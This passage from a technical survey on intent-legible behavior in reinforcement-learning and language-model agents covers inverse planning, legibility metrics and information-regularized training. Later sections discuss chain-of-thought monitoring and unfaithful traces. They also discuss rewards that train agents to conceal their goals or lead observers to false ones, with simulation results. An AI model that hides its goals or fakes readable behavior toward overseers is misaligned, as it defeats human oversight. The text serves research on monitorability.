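# Learning Intent-Expressive Behavior in Reinforcement-Learning and Language-Model Agents

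## What it means for an agent's behavior to express its intent

An agent's behavior is intent-expressive when someone watching can tell early and correctly what the agent is pursuing. Roboticists formalized the idea in 2013 for robots that work beside people, and other researchers have since applied it to software agents.

*Guess what I'm doing* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2022) uses a maze to illustrate how behavior can express intent. The maze contains two goals, A and B, and the agent is heading to B. One of the shortest routes to B runs straight through A, and a watcher who does not know the agent's goal will probably guess A until the agent has walked past it. Another route is equally short but turns away from A as soon as it can, which lets the watcher identify the goal almost at once. The agent performs equally well on both routes, so a designer who looks only at performance has no reason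 to notice the difference.

### Goals as reward functions

The maze is a Markov decision problem (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. An MDP has states (here, positions in the maze) and actions (up, down, left, right, stay put). Its transition probabilities give the chance of reaching each possible next state after an action. In Faria and colleagues' maze experiments, a move failed 15% of the time and the agent stayed where it was. An MDP also has a reward, a number attached to taking a given action in a given state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

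A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The value of a state, V, is the expected total discounted reward from that state if the agent acts optimally. The action value, or Q-value, is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action a in state x and acts optimally afterwards.

Q(x, a) = r(x, a) + γ · Σ P(y | x, a) V(y)

The sum runs over the possible next states y. An agent with the correct Q-values acts optimally by picking the action with the highest one. A designer who knows the transitions and rewards can compute the Q-values directly with dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning covers the harder case, in which the agent has to try actions, observe the rewards and adjust its policy.

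In the maze, the step toward A and the step away from A are both optimal for an agent going to B, so they have the same Q-value. Ordinary reinforcement learning will settle on one of them more or less arbitrarily.

In most of this literature, a goal is a reward function. Faria and colleagues give each possible goal its own reward function, and therefore its own MDP, over the same maze. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) makes the policy depend on the goal, so that one agent acts differently in the same state when its goal changes. "Intent" means only the reward function or task that the agent is currently optimizing, and implies no inner experience. An observer who concludes that the agent intends to reach B has worked out which reward function best explains its steps.

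### How an observer infers a goal

Working out a goal from behavior amounts to planning in reverse. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people carry a model of how a rational agent with a given goal would act in a given environment, and invert that model to explain what they see. Their later paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), gave the approach its usual name. The inversion is Bayes' rule:

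P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

The last term, the prior, is what the observer believed about the agent's goal before the agent moved. An observer with no prior knowledge can assign the same prior to every goal. The middle term, the likelihood, is difficult to determine because the observer has to know how probable these steps are for an agent with that goal.

The usual assumption is that the observer expects agents to act efficiently, an expectation psychologists call the principle of rational action. According to Liu and Spelke (2017), a long-standing proposal about intuitive psychology holds that people assume agents maximize rewards and minimize costs. They note that children attribute beliefs and desires on this basis by the age of five, but that the origins of the assumption in infancy remain in question.

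*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) used this principle to score a robot's movements. A longer article, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), gives the derivation. It starts from a cost C, such as path length, that represents what the observer considers efficient. The observer expects efficient paths but would not be very surprised by a slightly inefficient one, so the model makes the probability of a path proportional to exp(−C). Each extra unit of cost divides that probability by about 2.7.

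Now take a partial path. Among all the paths from the start to goal G, some begin with exactly the steps the observer has seen, and the likelihood is their share of the total probability. Adding up all paths is hard when a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, so Dragan and Srinivasa approximate each sum by its cheapest member. The result is

P(path so far | G) ≈ exp(−[C(path so far) + D(now, G)]) / exp(−D(start, G))

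where D(x, G) is the cost of the cheapest route from x to G. The numerator contains the cost already spent plus the cheapest way to finish. The denominator contains the cheapest route the agent could have taken from the beginning. What remains after the division is the size of the detour: if the steps so far would be a detour of k units for an agent going to G, the likelihood of G shrinks by a factor of exp(−k).

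Consider a small open grid with the start in the bottom left corner, A three squares to its right, and B three squares above A. Each step counts as 1. Suppose the agent is going to B and moves up first. Reaching A would now take five steps in total instead of three, a detour of two, so the likelihood of A drops to exp(−2), or about 0.14. The likelihood of B is still 1. With equal priors, the observer gives B a probability of 0.88 after one step and 0.98 after two. If the agent instead goes right, through A, its first three steps lie on a shortest path to both goals, so the probability of B stays at exactly 0.5 until the agent passes A.

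A human watcher would probably lean toward A during those three steps, but the formula doesn't capture this because of the approximation. A has only one shortest route, while B has 20, only one of which begins with three steps to the right. For an observer who treats those 20 as equally likely, three steps to the right are twenty times as probable for A as for B, which puts the probability of A at 0.95. Even on a toy grid, then, the answer depends on the observer model, which is the method's assumption about how the observer turns what they see into beliefs.

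The legibility score of Dragan and Srinivasa is a weighted average, over the whole movement, of the probability that the observer assigns to the true goal:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early in the motion. Their example is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration, which falls steadily to zero. An observer's confidence at the end therefore adds almost nothing to the score, which is reasonable because by then anyone can see where the arm has gone. On the grid, with a sum over steps in place of the integral, the route through A scores 0.56 and the route that goes up first scores 0.82.

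*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) applies nearly the same definition of legibility to teams of software agents, with the observer choosing the most probable goal after seeing a snippet of a trajectory. Once legibility is expressed as a number, a designer can include it, or a similar quantity, in the reward. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions* does this by adding one term, whose sign determines whether the agent signals its goal or hides it.

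### Legibility and predictability

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) showed that legibility and predictability can conflict. An action is legible if an observer who sees it can infer the goal, and predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Predictability is scored as exp(−C), where C is the path's cost, so the lowest-cost path is the most predictable.

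The distinction between predictability and legibility doesn't show in the maze, because both routes to B are equally efficient. It does show when a robot reaches for a green object that stands close to a red one. An observer would expect a straight reach, but most of that movement fits either object about equally well. If the hand swings out to the side away from the red object, the target becomes clear much sooner, but the movement is less predictable. For one such task with HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, Dragan and Srinivasa computed a predictability of 0.54 for the direct reach and 0.42 for the curved one, and a legibility of 0.63 for the direct reach and 0.67 for the curved one. They compare the difference to handwriting, which people expect to be less careful in a friend's diary than in what the friend writes for other readers.

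These scores are only as good as the cost function behind them, so a robot's motion may score as highly legible and still confuse the person next to it. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked people which movement matched their expectations, people favored the direct path for a dot on a screen and for a human arm, but not for the robot HERB. In a follow-up, five people each imagined a different reach for HERB, for a different reason. One expected it to grasp the bottle from above, and another expected it to brace itself against the other object.

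Exaggeration also has limits. With two candidate goals and a simple cost, a wider swing always gets a higher 2013 score. But real observers eventually begin to think that the robot is broken or is after neither object, possibilities that the formula does not include. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path and trust the model only below that cap. In a row of three objects, exaggeration does not help with the middle one at all, because bending the path either way suggests a neighbor.

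More fundamentally, whether behavior expresses intent depends on which goals the observer considers. A survey of the field, *Explicability?* (2018), points out that these may not include the agent's real goal. Predictable behavior has a similar weakness, since an agent can do what the observer expects while also accomplishing something else. This hardly matters when the candidates are two objects on a table, but it matters a great deal to an overseer looking for misbehavior that nobody thought to list.

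### Agents that act and also write

A language model is a program trained to predict text. A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task and can take actions, usually through tool calls, which are pieces of text that other software carries out as a web search, a file edit or a command. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes current systems that browse the internet, write and run code, and collaborate with other agents. This can be described as an MDP in which the state is everything the agent has read and done so far and the action is its next tool call or message. But nobody has a cost function for office work or software engineering comparable to path length in a maze, so the robotics formulas cannot be applied unchanged. The goal is also less precisely defined, because a user states the task in words, and the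 open question is often whether the agent is pursuing that task or some other one.

Unlike a robot arm, many of these agents write out intermediate steps in ordinary language before they answer or act. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or chain of thought (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, argued that developers should read these traces for signs of an intent to misbehave. The paper also warned that this monitoring would miss some misbehavior and might not remain possible.

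In practice, people seldom read an agent's behavior themselves. They commonly use another language model as a monitor, which reviews the agent's actions, its trace, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify a stated property of the agent's behavior from the evidence it has. That evidence can also include activations, the numerical states inside the agent's model (OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). In the tests of *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read traces did better than monitors that saw only actions.

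Still, an action and a trace are different sorts of evidence. An action has effects, and an agent has to give something up to fake it. On the grid, an agent going to B can pass for one going to A for three steps without losing any time, because the routes coincide. To keep up the appearance any longer, it has to stay near A, and every step it wastes there delays its reward. The delay may be small, and where two goals share a long route, an observer may learn nothing for a long time. But the agent cannot reach B without eventually going there, which is why an observer can learn something about its goal by assuming that it acts efficiently.

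A trace is text, so a model can easily write that it is going to A and then go to B. An observer can apply Bayes' rule to sentences as well as to steps, but would need to know how probable the text is given each goal, and the principle of rational action does not help much with that. In some cases the text does govern the action. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing things down, it has to do part of the work in the text. In other cases the model could have acted the same way without the text, which may leave out what mattered. *Do AI models want to be monitored?* observes that developers do not expressly train models to make their traces monitorable, so nothing guarantees that a trace reflects what drove a violation. Faithfulness is how accurately a trace reflects the process that produced the answer, and measuring it takes controlled tests.

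However, a trace can be far more informative than any movement. Three steps to the right can at most favor one of the goals on the observer's list, whereas a sentence can name a goal that was never on it. An overseer would like behavior that is as informative as text and as reliable as action, but it is not obvious that training can produce both. Can developers train agents to behave readably? If so, can an overseer rely on that behavior, even when the agent is pursuing a goal the overseer would want to stop?

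## Theory: how a reward can make a policy's goal readable

Training teaches an agent to prefer one behavior over another only if the two earn different rewards. In the maze, the task reward is the same for both of the equally short routes to B, so a designer who wants the agent to take the readable route has to add a term to the reward or replace it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ mainly in what they assume the observer expects of the agent and how much of the agent's past the observer remembers.

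For example, an agent at a junction can go left or right. It goes right with probability 0.1 when its goal is A and 0.9 when its goal is B. Before the agent moves, the observer considers A and B equally likely.

### Rewarding information about the goal

In *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, Strouse and colleagues add mutual information to the task reward. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. The agent maximizes

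J = E[task reward] + β · I(A; G | S)

where A is the action (not the goal A), G is the goal and S is the state. The weight β sets how much task reward a bit of information is worth.

Calculating the information takes a comparison between two policies. One is π_g, which the agent follows when its goal is g. The other is a goal-blind "base policy", the average of the agent's policies over all its possible goals:

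π₀(a | s) = Σ ρ(g) π_g(a | s)

Here ρ(g) is the probability that an episode starts with goal g. The base policy is what you would expect of the agent if you knew its habits but not its current goal. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π_g departs from it in a given state:

KL[π_g ‖ π₀] = Σ π_g(a | s) log( π_g(a | s) / π₀(a | s) )

The sum is over actions. I(A; G | S) is the average of this divergence over goals and over the states the agent visits.

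At the junction, the base policy goes right half the time. For an agent with goal B, the divergence is 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.5), which is 0.76 − 0.23, or about 0.53 bits. By symmetry, the divergence is the same for goal A.

Calculating the drop in the observer's uncertainty gives the same result. Entropy, −Σ b(g) log₂ b(g), measures how uncertain a belief b is, and it is 1 bit when two goals are equally likely. An observer who sees the agent go right gives B a probability of 0.9, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits. Seeing the agent go left gives the other goal a probability of 0.9, so either move reduces the observer's uncertainty by 0.53 bits. If the two policies never chose the same action, one move would remove the full bit of uncertainty, and if they were identical, it would remove none.

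To train the agent, Strouse and colleagues use a policy-gradient method, which runs episodes and adjusts the policy's parameters in whatever direction raises the objective. A change to the policy has two effects on the information. It changes how distinctive the agent's actions are in a given state, and it changes how often the agent reaches that state. The update at step t therefore has two terms:

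∇J(t) = (R̃_t − V_g(s_t)) · ∇log π_g(a_t | s_t) + β · ∇KL[π_g ‖ π₀]

The KL term makes the action probabilities in the current state differ more from the base policy's. The term with R̃_t accounts for future rewards. R̃_t is the discounted sum of rewards from step t onward, where each reward is the task reward plus β times the divergence in that state. V_g(s_t) is the total that the agent usually collects from s_t. When R̃_t exceeds V_g(s_t), the update makes the action a_t more probable. An agent can therefore learn to walk to a place where it will be able to signal, even if an observer can learn nothing from its current step.

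The designer can estimate both terms from sampled episodes without a model of the environment's dynamics or of the observer, and the agent never has to meet an observer during training. Strouse and colleagues had in mind agents that train alone and later work beside others, because training with a real partner can be expensive or dangerous.

An observer can sometimes see an agent's state but not its actions, as when a person watching a robot arm cannot see the torques at its joints. Strouse and colleagues use I(S; G) for such cases, which is the information that the state carries about the goal. It is the average of log(p(s | g) / p(s)), where p(s | g) is the share of time the agent spends in state s when its goal is g. Suppose an agent spends 30% of its steps on one square when its goal is B and 10% when its goal is A, so 20% overall. A visit to that square scores +0.58 bits under goal B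 and −1 bit under goal A.

This version is harder to optimize. The agent has to count its visits to every state under every goal, and when states are continuous, it needs an approximate density instead of counts. The update also has to make the agent visit the square less often under the other goals, using an episode generated under the current one. To do this, it weights each episode by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the actions taken. At the junction, a move to the right under goal B gets a weight of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, when used to adjust the policy for goal A. The weights multiply across steps, so their product can become extremely small or large over a long episode.

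Zero mutual information guarantees that no observer can beat chance at guessing the goal from the actions. A positive value, however, is only an upper bound on what an observer can learn. Strouse and colleagues point out that an observer with limited computing resources may be unable to decode everything the agent makes available.

A worse problem is that the bound doesn't depend on which action signals which goal. Suppose training swapped the two policies, so that the agent usually went left when its goal was B. The actions would still carry 0.53 bits about the goal, and an observer who had watched many episodes would read them correctly, but a newcomer who expected the original habits would be wrong nine times out of ten. The task reward discourages codes that make the agent worse at its task, but when two codes earn the same task reward, the objective doesn't favor the one that a person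 would understand.

The number of bits also doesn't determine how often an observer guesses correctly. Strouse and colleagues argue that with two goals the two rise together, because the entropy of a belief rises with the probability that the best guess is wrong. That relation holds for any single belief but not for averages over actions. An agent that waits 47% of the time whatever its goal, and otherwise always goes left for A and right for B, also conveys 0.53 bits through its actions. But an observer who has to guess after one action will be wrong 23% of the time with this agent, compared with 10% for the agent at the junction.

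The bonus also does not depend on what the observer has already seen. The base policy weights the goals by their starting probabilities in every state, whereas the exact conditional information would weight them by their probabilities given that the agent is in that state. Suppose the agent has gone right once, so that the observer gives B a probability of 0.9, and it now reaches a second junction just like the first. The next move will reduce the observer's uncertainty by only 0.21 bits on average, but the agent earns the full 0.53 bits again. Over ten such junctions, it would collect 5.3 bits for revealing a goal that took one bit to specify. This does no harm if signaling takes no extra effort, but if each signal requires a detour, the agent will keep taking detours after the observer has understood the goal.

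The "action" in this definition can be a piece of text rather than a movement, and later training experiments apply the same quantity to reasoning traces.

### Tracking the observer's belief

Miura and Zilberstein (2020), in *Maximizing Plan Legibility in Stochastic Environments*, specify the observer in advance. Their observer does inverse planning, and expects the agent to prefer better actions without always choosing the best:

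π_g(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q_g(s, a))

In this formula β is how rational the observer takes the agent to be. It is unrelated to the weight β in the mutual-information objective, although papers use the same letter for both. At β = 0 the observer expects random actions, and at a very large β the observer expects the best action almost every time. After each step the observer applies Bayes' rule:

b′(g) ∝ P_g(s′ | s, a) · π_g(a | s) · b(g)

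The old belief is b, the new one is b′, and P_g is the chance of moving from s to s′ if the goal is g. When the environment works the same way for every goal, P_g cancels.

Miura and Zilberstein then define a "legible MDP", in which a state combines the agent's situation with the observer's current belief. The reward for each step is minus the distance between b′ and the ideal belief, which gives the true goal a probability of 1. With Euclidean distance, an agent at the junction whose goal is B receives −0.14 for going right and −1.27 for going left. The reward depends on which goal is true, so the agent receives a much lower reward for a misleading step.

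Because the observer's belief is part of the state, the agent can act differently in the same place depending on what the observer already thinks. It can take a detour while the observer is unsure and go straight once the observer is sure. Miura and Zilberstein illustrate this planning with an agent that stacks lettered blocks to spell either ARMS or RAMS. Taking the S off the stack is the efficient first move for both words, so it doesn't show which one the agent is spelling. To show that it is spelling ARMS, the agent first puts the R on top of the A, which makes RAMS less efficient to spell and therefore less plausible.

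Miura and Zilberstein later generalized the idea to the observer-aware MDP in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, letting the reward be any function of the state, the action and the observer's belief. The designer can also add candidates to the observer's list, such as an agent that acts at random, and apply a penalty whenever the observer begins to suspect that it is watching that agent. This discourages the exaggeration that the 2013 legibility score rewarded without limit. In their maze example, a purely legible agent moves away from both goals to rule one of them out, and adding the random agent to the list makes this detour smaller.

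Solving an observer-aware MDP takes a lot of computation. The standard algorithm for MDPs, value iteration, repeatedly updates a single value for each state. In an observer-aware MDP, a square in the maze has no single value, because the reward the agent can still earn from there depends on the observer's belief, which depends on every step so far. With five possible actions at each step, there are almost ten million possible sequences of ten actions.

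A planner can include the observer's belief in the state, which restores the Markov property. But beliefs are continuous, so the new problem has infinitely many states (Lepers, Thomas and Buffet, 2025, *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*). *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) rounds the belief to the points of a regular grid. With probabilities in steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible beliefs about two goals, 1,001 about five and 92,378 about ten, and the planner needs a value for each belief in every square the agent can occupy.

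Reformulating the problem is unlikely to remove the difficulty altogether. Miura and Zilberstein proved that planning over a finite horizon for a Bayesian observer is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and no known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential time in the worst case. The proof translates a logical formula into a planning task in which the agent sets variables to true or false. Each time the agent sets a variable to false, the observer's belief in a matching candidate drops to zero permanently, so the final belief records all the agent's choices. The problem remains NP-hard even if the environment is deterministic and the agent's policy cannot depend on the past.

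Miura and Zilberstein (2020) observed that a maximally legible policy can earn arbitrarily less task reward than an optimal one. In their example, a driver at an intersection does not intend to yield to an oncoming car that is waiting to turn. Speeding up makes that intention clear, but a driver who maximizes only legibility might not stop when the car in front slows down.

They therefore allow only actions that cost little in the current state:

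V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ≤ δ

V* and Q* are the optimal values for the task itself. A limit on the loss over a whole episode would be closer to what a designer usually wants, but the standard method for enforcing one needs a variable for every reachable state, and a legible MDP has too many. Under a per-step limit, the losses can total as much as δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent could lose up to 0.5 in total while staying within the limit at every step.

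Miura and Zilberstein derive the observer-aware MDP from a more general multi-agent model by assuming, among other things, that the observer only watches, that the agent knows how the observer reasons, and that the observer sees every state and action. Lepers and colleagues drop the last assumption, so their agent may choose a path where the observer can see it. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) returns to the multi-agent model for teams whose members must recognize each other's goals while they work.

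### Dropping the history

Faria and colleagues set out to handle uncertain environments without this expense. In their method, PoLMDP, the legibility reward replaces the task reward. For an agent with goal n it is

r_n(x, a) = exp(β Q_n(x, a)) / Σ exp(β Q_m(x, a))

where the sum runs over all the goals m, and Q_m is the Q-value for an agent with goal m. The reward is close to 1 when the action is much better for the agent's own goal than for any other, and close to 0 when it is much better for another goal.

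The reward depends only on the current state and action, so the problem is again an ordinary MDP with the same squares. With ten goals, a designer solves ten ordinary MDPs to get the Q-values and one more with the new reward. In the maze, stepping away from A is a poor choice for an agent going to A, so the new reward gives an agent going to B more for that step than for a step toward A. The two routes to B were tied, and this difference makes the agent prefer the one that makes its goal readable.

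With two goals, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_B − Q_A))) for an agent with goal B, which means that only the difference between the Q-values counts. Take β = 5 and suppose that the agent can choose between a direct step and a detour:

| Action | Q_A | Q_B | Legibility reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct step | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Detour | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |

The detour earns more, although it gives up 0.35 of the 0.85 that the agent could expect from its task. It is bad for B but worse for A, and the formula rewards the difference between Q_B and Q_A. An action with Q_B = −3 and Q_A = −3.5 would earn the same 0.92. The agent maximizes the discounted sum of these rewards, so the reward for one step does not determine its whole route. Still, the reward does not set a minimum level of task performance, whereas δ does in the constrained legible MDP.

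The parameter β affects how much the agent gains by exaggerating. The detour's advantage is 0.07 at β = 5, 0.04 at β = 1, where every action looks ambiguous, and 0.001 at β = 20, where both actions look conclusive. Because the reward is always positive, it has to continue at the goal. If the episode ended when the agent arrived at B, the agent could collect more reward by lingering nearby.

PoLMDP requires less computation because it assumes a more forgetful observer, who starts every step believing equally in all the goals. So, as with mutual information, the agent has no reason to stop signaling once its goal is obvious.

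PoLMDP's observer is also not quite Bayesian. In the legible MDP, the observer computes the probability of an action under a goal by dividing exp(βQ) by its sum over all the actions the agent could have taken. PoLMDP divides by a sum over goals instead, so it doesn't compare the action with its alternatives. Suppose the direct step and the detour are the agent's only options. A Bayesian observer would give B a probability of 0.48 after the direct step and 0.66 after the detour, because the direct step is the better choice for both goals and is therefore very weak evidence of which one the agent has. PoLMDP ranks the two actions in the same order, but its values of 0.85 and 0.92 are not a Bayesian observer's beliefs.

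The omission matters most when one goal is nearer than another. In the small grid from the 2013 legibility calculation, A is to the right of the start and B is above A. If arriving at a goal is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and β is 5, PoLMDP gives an agent going to B a reward of 0.42 for stepping up and 0.25 for stepping right. Up is again the better choice, but 0.42 is less than an even chance, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's formula gave B a probability of 0.88 after the same step. A is closer to the start, so all the Q-values for A are higher there. This lowers PoLMDP's reward for B, even though the agent did not choose where to start.

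### Rewarding a fall in uncertainty

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the task reward and the observer's memory, and add a bonus for reducing the observer's uncertainty:

R_L = R + β · L, where L = H(τ) − H(τ, a)

H(τ) is the entropy of the observer's belief after the trajectory τ. H(τ, a) is that entropy after the agent also takes action a, averaged over the states the agent might reach. The observer updates the belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the agent follows an ordinary policy, which Liu and colleagues obtain by training an agent without the bonus.

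At the junction, this bonus is 0.53 bits for an agent with goal B whether it goes right or left, even though going left leaves the observer 90% sure of A. The true goal does not appear in L, so the agent earns the bonus for making the observer confident, whether or not the observer is correct.

Adding up the bonuses over an episode reveals another difficulty. The entropy after one step is the entropy before the next, so all the intermediate terms cancel:

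(H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (H_{T−1} − H_T) = H₀ − H_T

Without discounting, the total bonus depends only on the observer's beliefs at the start and end. In a maze where the observer is always certain of the goal by the time the agent reaches its exit, every route earns the same total bonus, so the bonus doesn't affect which route is best. Any preference for early signals must come from the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a bit that the agent reveals on its first step is worth 1, and one that it reveals on its tenth is worth 0.39.

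Even with discounting, the bonus doesn't depend on whether the observer's belief is correct. Compare two agents with goal B over three steps. One makes the observer 90% sure of A, then returns the belief to 50/50, and then makes the observer 90% sure of B. Its discounted bonus is 0.53 × (1 − 0.9 + 0.81), or 0.48 bits. The other leaves the belief at 50/50 for two steps and makes the observer 90% sure of B on the third, for 0.43 bits. The bonus therefore rewards an agent more for misleading the observer first, although the task reward limits this behavior because the agent still has to reach B.

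A simple remedy is to reward the change in the logarithm of the belief in the true goal. At the junction, an agent with goal B would then earn +0.85 bits for going right and −2.32 bits for going left. Weighted by how often the agent goes each way, these rewards again average 0.53 bits. The mutual-information bonus is that average, so it already counts the occasional misleading step against the agent and does not have the same fault. If the agent went right 95% of the time under goal B instead of 90%, the mutual information would rise from 0.53 to 0.62 bits.

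The observer's memory also complicates learning. Liu and colleagues use Q-learning, which keeps one estimate for each combination of state and action. But the same step from the same square can earn a different bonus depending on how the agent got there, and a single estimate can only average over those histories. A designer can avoid this by including the observer's belief in the state, but this introduces the same difficulty that makes observer-aware planning hard.

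### Correcting a policy after training

A designer can also leave training alone. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy regularization for legible behavior*, start with a set of policies that an agent has already learned, and adjust the Q-values when the agent chooses its actions:

Q_leg(π, s, a) = Q(π, s, a) + α · log P(π | a, s)

P(π | a, s) is the probability that an observer who sees action a in state s assigns to π, the agent's actual policy. Its logarithm is zero if the observer is certain that the policy is π, and falls steeply as the observer becomes convinced of a different one. The weight α sets the strength of the correction. Since the correction is applied to policies that are already trained, a designer can try a different model of the observer without retraining the agent.

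Because the task value stays in the sum, the agent takes a detour only if the gain in the observer's log belief, multiplied by α, exceeds the loss in task value. In the earlier choice between a direct step and a detour, the Bayesian observer's belief in B was 0.48 after the direct step and 0.66 after the detour. The difference between their natural logarithms is 0.32, and the detour lowers task value by 0.35, so the agent takes it only if α is above about 1.09. A large enough α will always override the task, but here the designer can at least see how much task value the agent will give up for a given gain in log belief.

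Persiani and Hellström call a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from the other policies on a list. This definition, too, doesn't require the agent to have a place to reach, so it covers tasks with no end point, such as collecting rewards along a tunnel for as long as possible.

However, the correction only changes the ranking of the actions available now. Unlike the policy-gradient update of Strouse and colleagues, it does not account for future opportunities to signal. The observer also begins with equal beliefs at every step, as in PoLMDP.

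The table shows what four of these constructions pay an agent with goal B at the junction, before any weighting against the task.

| Construction | Goes right | Goes left |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the base policy (Strouse and colleagues), bits | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Minus the distance to the ideal belief (Miura and Zilberstein) | −0.14 | −1.27 |
| Fall in entropy (Liu and colleagues), bits | 0.53 | 0.53 |
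| Log belief in the true policy (Persiani and Hellström), natural log | −0.11 | −2.30 |

The divergence is the same in both columns because it depends on all of the policy's action probabilities in that state, and training adjusts it by changing those probabilities.

Persiani and Hellström treat their correction as one case of a broader scheme, the Mirror Agent Model. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes the agent with one Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, and the observer's idea of the agent with another. The two networks have the same structure but may have different probabilities, and the agent acts to keep the distance between them small. The result is legibility if the designer measures the distance between the networks' goals, and predictability if the designer measures it between their plans. The distance can also be used to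 rank sentences the agent might say by how much each would bring the observer's network closer to the agent's. The paper went online in 2026, but Persiani's *Thesis Contents* lists it as a 2022 workshop paper, and the 2022 article on legible policies already uses the name.

Having two networks makes it possible to model an observer who misunderstands the agent. In their tests of legible policies, however, Persiani and Hellström gave the observer the agent's Q-values and list of policies, so the resulting behavior is legible to an observer who already knows both. They acknowledge that the assumption of a shared structure may not hold in general, and suggest that the agent could first explain its model to the user.

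Even a perfect observer model cannot guarantee a readable plan. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026), a paper on classical planning, notes that some tasks are so constrained that no sufficiently legible plan exists. One example is a maze in which both goals lie at the end of one corridor.

### Rewarding concealment

If a designer makes β negative in the objective of Strouse and colleagues, the agent loses reward for every bit that its actions reveal about its goal, so it learns to make its policies for different goals as similar as it can. At the junction, the probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 would move toward each other until any further change lost more task reward than it gained through concealment. In the maze, the agent can hide its goal without losing task reward by taking the route through A. An agent with a positive β and one with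 a negative β can therefore reach B equally fast but differ in how readable they are. An overseer cannot tell from an agent's competence alone whether its behavior will be readable.

A designer can also conceal an agent's goal by accident. Strouse and colleagues point out that Teh and colleagues had already proposed a similar update with a negative β, but to help an agent reuse what it learned on one task when working on another. Their method keeps the agent's task-specific policies close to a shared base policy, which makes them harder to tell apart. Strouse and colleagues note this link between transfer and concealment but do not explore it.

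The designer of an observer-aware MDP can also make an agent's goal harder to read by changing which belief earns the reward. Miura and Zilberstein show that the same framework can produce an agent that leads the observer to believe in a false goal, or one that keeps the observer as uncertain as possible. In the second case, the designer has to include the task reward, because the agent could otherwise keep the observer uncertain by doing nothing.

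The formula for leading an observer to infer a false goal is the legibility formula with a different goal filled in. When a designer rewards an agent for making the observer believe its goal is B, the agent learns to look as though it is pursuing B. This is honest only if the agent is actually pursuing B, and in all these constructions the designer supplies that fact. If training has given the agent some other objective, the reward will still favor whatever behavior looks most like pursuing B.

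An observer who knows about such a reward should not assume that the agent's behavior shows its real goal. Most models of goal inference assume that the agent does not know anyone is watching. Miura and Zilberstein describe an agent that goes to Y to create a false impression. An observer aware of the manipulation may conclude that the real goal is X. Their framework can model such an observer, but the designer then has to specify how far each side anticipates the other.

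## Simulation experiments with programs as observers

Researchers often test a legible agent on another program before they test it on people. A program can watch thousands of episodes, and researchers can also make it the agent's teammate and count the steps the team needs. But the result depends on how the program learned to interpret the agent's behavior. In some experiments the observer trained for hundreds of thousands of steps alongside the agent it was watching, and in others it started with a good model of how the agent plans.

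### Signaling and hiding on a small grid

*Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* tests the mutual-information bonus on two agents, Alice and Bob, who move on a 5×5 grid with a goal in each upper corner. In each episode one goal is worth +1 and the other −1. Alice knows which is which, and Bob has to find out by watching her. Strouse and colleagues trained Alice alone, then froze her policy and trained Bob beside her. They set the weight β on the bonus to 0.025 to train Alice to share her goal, −0.025 to train her to hide it, and zero for comparison.

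With the positive weight, Alice went left from most squares when her goal was on the left and right when it was on the right, so her first step revealed the goal. With the negative weight, she walked up as far as she could and turned only when waiting longer would have delayed her. Neither habit made her noticeably slower, but Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid it than when she shared it. His results with a weight of zero fell in between, closer to the sharing case.

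Strouse and colleagues trained five Alices per condition and ten Bobs per Alice, but plotted only each Alice's best Bob. This is reasonable for estimating what a capable partner or rival could learn, though a typical Bob may have done worse. Each Bob also had 200,000 steps to learn one Alice's habits. An observer new to that Alice would probably have read her correctly too, because on this grid an Alice who went right to signal the left goal would have wasted steps.

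In a second game, Alice can control what she reveals only by giving up reward. Each agent must pick up a key before entering one of two doors, and can carry only one key. Alice has a separate key for each door and a master key that opens both. Heading for a single-door key immediately reveals her goal, but the master key lies on a longer path. Bob starts closer to the doors, so he wins if he learns the goal early.

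With β at −0.25, Alice learned to take the master key in about half of the training runs. The Bobs who trained beside these Alices beat or tied them much less than half the time, compared with nearly 100% when Alice had a positive weight or none. In the other half of the runs, she apparently never settled on the detour. The game is evidence that an agent will take a detour to conceal its goal. It doesn't show that an agent will take one to reveal its goal, because the shortest path already revealed it and the Alices with a positive weight took that path.

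### Larger mazes

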